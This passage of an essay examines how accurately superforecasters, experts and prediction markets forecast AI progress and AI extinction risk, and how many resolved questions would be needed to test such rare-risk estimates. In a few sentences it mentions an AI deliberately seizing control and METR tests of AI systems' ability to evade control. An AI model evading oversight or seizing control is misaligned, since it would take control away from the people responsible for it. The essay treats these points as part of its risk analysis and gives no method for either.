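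Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing the right group. Taking the median of participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. But the evidence that the medians beat the no-change algorithm was only weak, and they didn't beat the trend.

The institute also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their forecasts of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of long-term risks were all close to zero. Skill and beliefs about risk could still be related, because a score from 38 questions depends heavily on luck, which weakens the measured correlation. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which a study of this size could miss.

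The experts' better results on AI are also relevant to only a small part of the XPT's main disagreement, because that disagreement was mostly about what would happen once AGI existed, which none of the 38 questions tested.

### Were forecasters always too slow on AI?

Superforecasters had already underestimated AI progress in an earlier test. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores and compared them with the results. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters recruited through the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins. Machine-learning researchers also underestimated it at first but had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters still hadn't caught up. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated,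 meaning their probabilities most closely matched how often things happened.

Metaculus has a weaker record on AI questions in general. In its own analysis, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI, which is better than always answering 50% but much worse than the site's 0.108 on all questions that resolved in 2021. AI questions may just be harder. Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also underestimated progress on benchmarks, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

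The broadest recent comparison is Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, and he joined LEAP that August. In October 2026 he compared his own forecasts, and those of several other groups, with what had happened over 18 months:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
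| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

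Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most other people's but still far too low. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He thinks AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. "Slightly" understates the error at the upper end of that range, where developments took three times as long as the leaders expected.

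AI researchers' forecasts were especially poor on mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. An AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't yet formally validated the result. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

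Todd's comparison is biased towards finding that people's forecasts were too low. Several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, and he wrote in October. A growing quantity can exceed a forecast before the deadline and show that it was too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline arrives. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue may turn out to be much too high, but nobody could mark it wrong until the year ended.

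He also chose which forecasts to discuss and doesn't score them with a proper scoring rule. Most of them concern abilities that improved together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

Forecasts in a separate survey had much smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent expected AI to reach 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. Their forecasts were 12.6 percentage points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. So forecasters sometimes predict AI progress accurately a year ahead, but when they are wrong, they still tend to underestimate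 it.

If superforecasters expect too little AI progress, their estimates of catastrophe are probably somewhat low as well, but the correction is likely to be modest. The LEAP experts' median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 only doubled when they assumed rapid progress, and we can't use benchmark results to check whether that increase was right.

### The same questions on different forums

Comparing two forums' overall Brier scores can be misleading because the scores depend on the questions as well as the forecasters' skill. A forecaster who gives exactly the right probability q expects a score of q(1 − q). If one forum asks only about events with a 5% chance and another asks only about coin flips, forecasters who give exactly the right probabilities will average 0.0475 on the first and 0.25 on the second. The first forum's score looks about five times better even though its forecasters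 are no more skilled.

Prediction platforms differ in their mix of topics. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that sport dominates trading on Kalshi, while 42.5% of Polymarket's markets fall into a miscellaneous category that includes celebrity news and memes. Kalshi had 38,058 markets on finance, and Polymarket had 2,648.

A fair comparison of two platforms' accuracy uses the same questions and forecasts from the same days, since predicting an event gets easier as it approaches. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* makes this comparison for 64 questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Metaculus had an average Brier score of 0.084 and Manifold 0.107 (lower is better), and Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64 questions.

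The analyst worked for Metaculus, and the person running the bot had picked questions to their own taste, many of them about the war in Ukraine. Metaculus also had far more forecasters on these questions, so its advantage may come from the size of its crowd rather than from asking for probabilities instead of bets. The analyst also points out that a trader could have made money on Manifold by copying Metaculus. If traders now do this, the gap may have shrunk.

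Superforecasters have beaten a real-money market on interest rates. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 central-bank meetings, each of which could end in a rise, a cut or no change. The superforecasters scored 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126, where lower is better. The superforecasters were also ahead on 76% of the 1,756 daily forecasts, but those forecasts cover only 25 decisions, so they amount to far fewer than 1,756 separate tests. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the result.

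The ranking of exchanges on election questions can depend on how accuracy is measured. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports a study of the 2024 American election in which Kalshi's accuracy was 78% and Polymarket's 67%, with a smaller exchange, PredictIt, ahead of both. That study counted the share of markets that predicted the outcome better than chance, which ignores how confident each price was. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports Brier scores for the same contests, and in the state races Polymarket was slightly ahead of Kalshi, with scores such as 0.084 against 0.094 (lower is better).

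Kalshi and Polymarket both beat the models built from opinion polls in the national presidential race. But on control of the House of Representatives, a trader who bet according to FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model would have made 32 cents for every dollar staked on Kalshi and 40 cents on Polymarket. Kalshi was also less accurate on individual House districts, where its markets ran for only six days and attracted little money. Many of the markets on extinction also attract little money.

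Prediction markets may not need real money to be accurate. Hypermind (2026), which runs a play-money market with cash prizes for the best traders, reports that it is about as accurate as Kalshi and Polymarket. Hypermind scored all three with the same method but apparently not on the same questions, so the result is suggestive at most.

Good matched data are hard to collect. Manifund's *Comparing forecasting platform accuracy* found only 43 questions with matching rules across Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, and its results weren't ready to publish because the data contained errors. The developer wasabipesto has built a public site that compares these three platforms and Kalshi, and concludes that prediction markets are "pretty well calibrated". That finding is useful for questions about elections and interest rates, but a market that is well calibrated between 5% and 95% can still be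 badly wrong about a risk of one in a thousand.

### Forecasts that run for years

Forecasts become less accurate as the deadline moves further away, but the decline is slower for skilled forecasters. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But 300 days is only about one-ninetieth of the time left until 2100.

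*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, an attempt to measure the effect on Manifold, had more discouraging results. It compared prices with the base rate, which is how often markets of a given kind resolve Yes. For markets that lasted about a year, prices a few days after opening were hardly more accurate than the base rate. In markets tagged "AI safety", the Brier score (lower is better) of early prices was only 11% lower than that of always forecasting the base rate, while the score of prices three days before resolution was 66% lower.

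A reader pointed out that the analyst had selected the markets behind these figures partly by how long they lasted and how many traders they ended up with, which nobody could have known when the early prices formed. The analyst agreed and decided to withdraw the post. Early prices were also too high by about 8 percentage points on average, but much of that bias may come from thousands of markets on whether people would keep their New Year's resolutions, so it would be a mistake to subtract 8 points from Manifold's 14% for AI extinction.

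The XPT's next batch of results, due in 2030, will extend the record to about eight years. One question asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A Yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a No would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one (99% divided by 91%). As with nearly every question about catastrophe, this one can provide strong evidence only if the less likely outcome happens.

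### Three ways to justify a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, think no amount of accuracy on short-range questions would make estimates of extinction risk from AI fit for public policy. In their view, forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic only from past cases, a theory, or their own judgment.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. The estimate depends on which drivers count as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that changing the class might move it by only 20% or so. The choice of class matters more for political events. Tetlock has argued that even Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 belonged to several classes, such as failed negotiations and forced changes of currency.

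Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a matter of degree, but they think human extinction from AI is far beyond anything Tetlock had in mind. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. They argue that none of these helps us judge whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

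Forecasters can use a good theory in place of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining observations with the well-understood physics of orbits. No comparable theory predicts how AI developers, governments and AI systems will behave over the rest of the century.

That leaves the forecasters' own judgment, which has no track record on extinction. If they had been right about similar things before, a reader might trust them anyway, as people trust a doctor who can't fully explain a diagnosis. Good results on elections or benchmarks are a reason to trust their extinction forecasts only if the same skill applies to both.

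Narayanan and Kapoor object, partly on democratic grounds, to governments treating forecasts of extinction risk like an insurer's estimates. They think a government that restricts the release of AI models burdens particular people and owes them reasons they can examine. If two writers announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would change the law before seeing their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting as research, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

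### How many questions would separate 0.1% from 1%

A track record can't easily fill this gap. Suppose a forecaster, Nadia, gives each of many independent disasters a 0.1% chance, and the true chance is either 0.1% or 1%. We decide which it is by counting how many of the disasters happen.

If each of n questions has a true chance q of resolving as a disaster, the probability that none does is (1 − q)ⁿ. For the 38 questions the institute could score in the XPT, this is 96% if Nadia is right and 68% if q is 1%. A record with no disasters would therefore be only weak evidence for her view, since it is 1.4 times as likely if she is right as it is if q is 1%.

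The table shows how many questions we would need to keep the chance of trusting her wrongly at 5%:

| Questions | We reject 0.1% if we see | Chance of rejecting it when it is right | Chance of accepting it when the truth is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1 or more disasters | 26% | 5% |
| 473 | 2 or more | 8% | 5% |
| 628 | 3 or more | 2.6% | 5% |

With 299 questions, a single disaster would discredit Nadia even if she were right. Keeping both kinds of error at 5% or less takes 628 questions. If only one such question resolved each year, the test would take more than six centuries. The XPT's forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 were 0.38% and 3%. Testing them the same way would take about 210 independent cases, each a separate world observed until 2100.

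A forecaster could be wrong about every rare disaster by a factor of ten and still win tournaments, so ordinary leaderboards won't reveal the error either. If Nadia says 0.1% and the true probability is 1%, her average Brier score is worse by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. The gap between Metaculus and Manifold on their 64 shared questions was 0.023, almost 300 times as large.

The calculation undermines confident low estimates just as much. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives no more reason to believe the superforecasters' 0.38% than the experts' 3%, and someone who rejects both numbers can't claim to know that the risk is negligible.

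### Learning from smaller disasters

One option is to test forecasters on smaller disasters, which should happen often enough to score forecasts against. LEAP already asks about an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, but superforecasters and experts gave it similar probabilities, so the outcome will reveal little about which group is more accurate. To learn more, a forum would have to ask about a series of death tolls, say 50, 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million, and find the lowest one at which the two groups clearly disagree. That question would be the earliest useful test.

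Extrapolating from small disasters to large ones is much harder. Suppose AI causes a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths once every five years, and each tenfold increase in the death toll makes disasters three times rarer. A disaster that kills at least 800 million people would then have a yearly chance of about 0.03%. If each tenfold increase makes disasters five times rarer instead, the chance is about 0.0015%, twenty times lower. Forecasters would need data on roughly a hundred disasters to tell these two patterns apart. An AI that deliberately seized control might not follow either pattern, since it could kill nearly everyone without causing any smaller disasters first.

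Smaller disasters could still test some of the reasons behind the forecasts. A year or two after a serious accident, it should be clearer whether such accidents frighten governments into acting, as some of LEAP's experts expected. The answer to the question about METR's tests could also provide evidence about AI systems' ability to evade control.

Another reply is that governments have to decide something anyway. A government that does nothing about AI is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the cost, even if no official ever writes down a probability. Writing it down at least lets other people challenge it. Suppose a policy costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. On expected losses alone, it is worth adopting if

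p > $10 billion / (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.1%.

LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, and its superforecasters at 2.4%. If those figures are even roughly right, both groups should support the policy. Their disagreement would matter for a policy that cost $300 billion, because the threshold would then be 3%, between the two estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the same calculation works for the alien landing. If the imagined damage is large enough, almost any guess will clear the threshold, so the calculation is only as good as the reason for believing that the risk is above 0.1% rather than, say, 0.001%. The case for some policies doesn't depend much on the exact number. Nuclear experts and superforecasters both favoured the crisis line, although their estimates of the risk differed fivefold. It is cheap and would also be useful in crises too small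 to kill 10 million people. A long halt to AI development is expensive, so the case for it depends heavily on the size of the risk.
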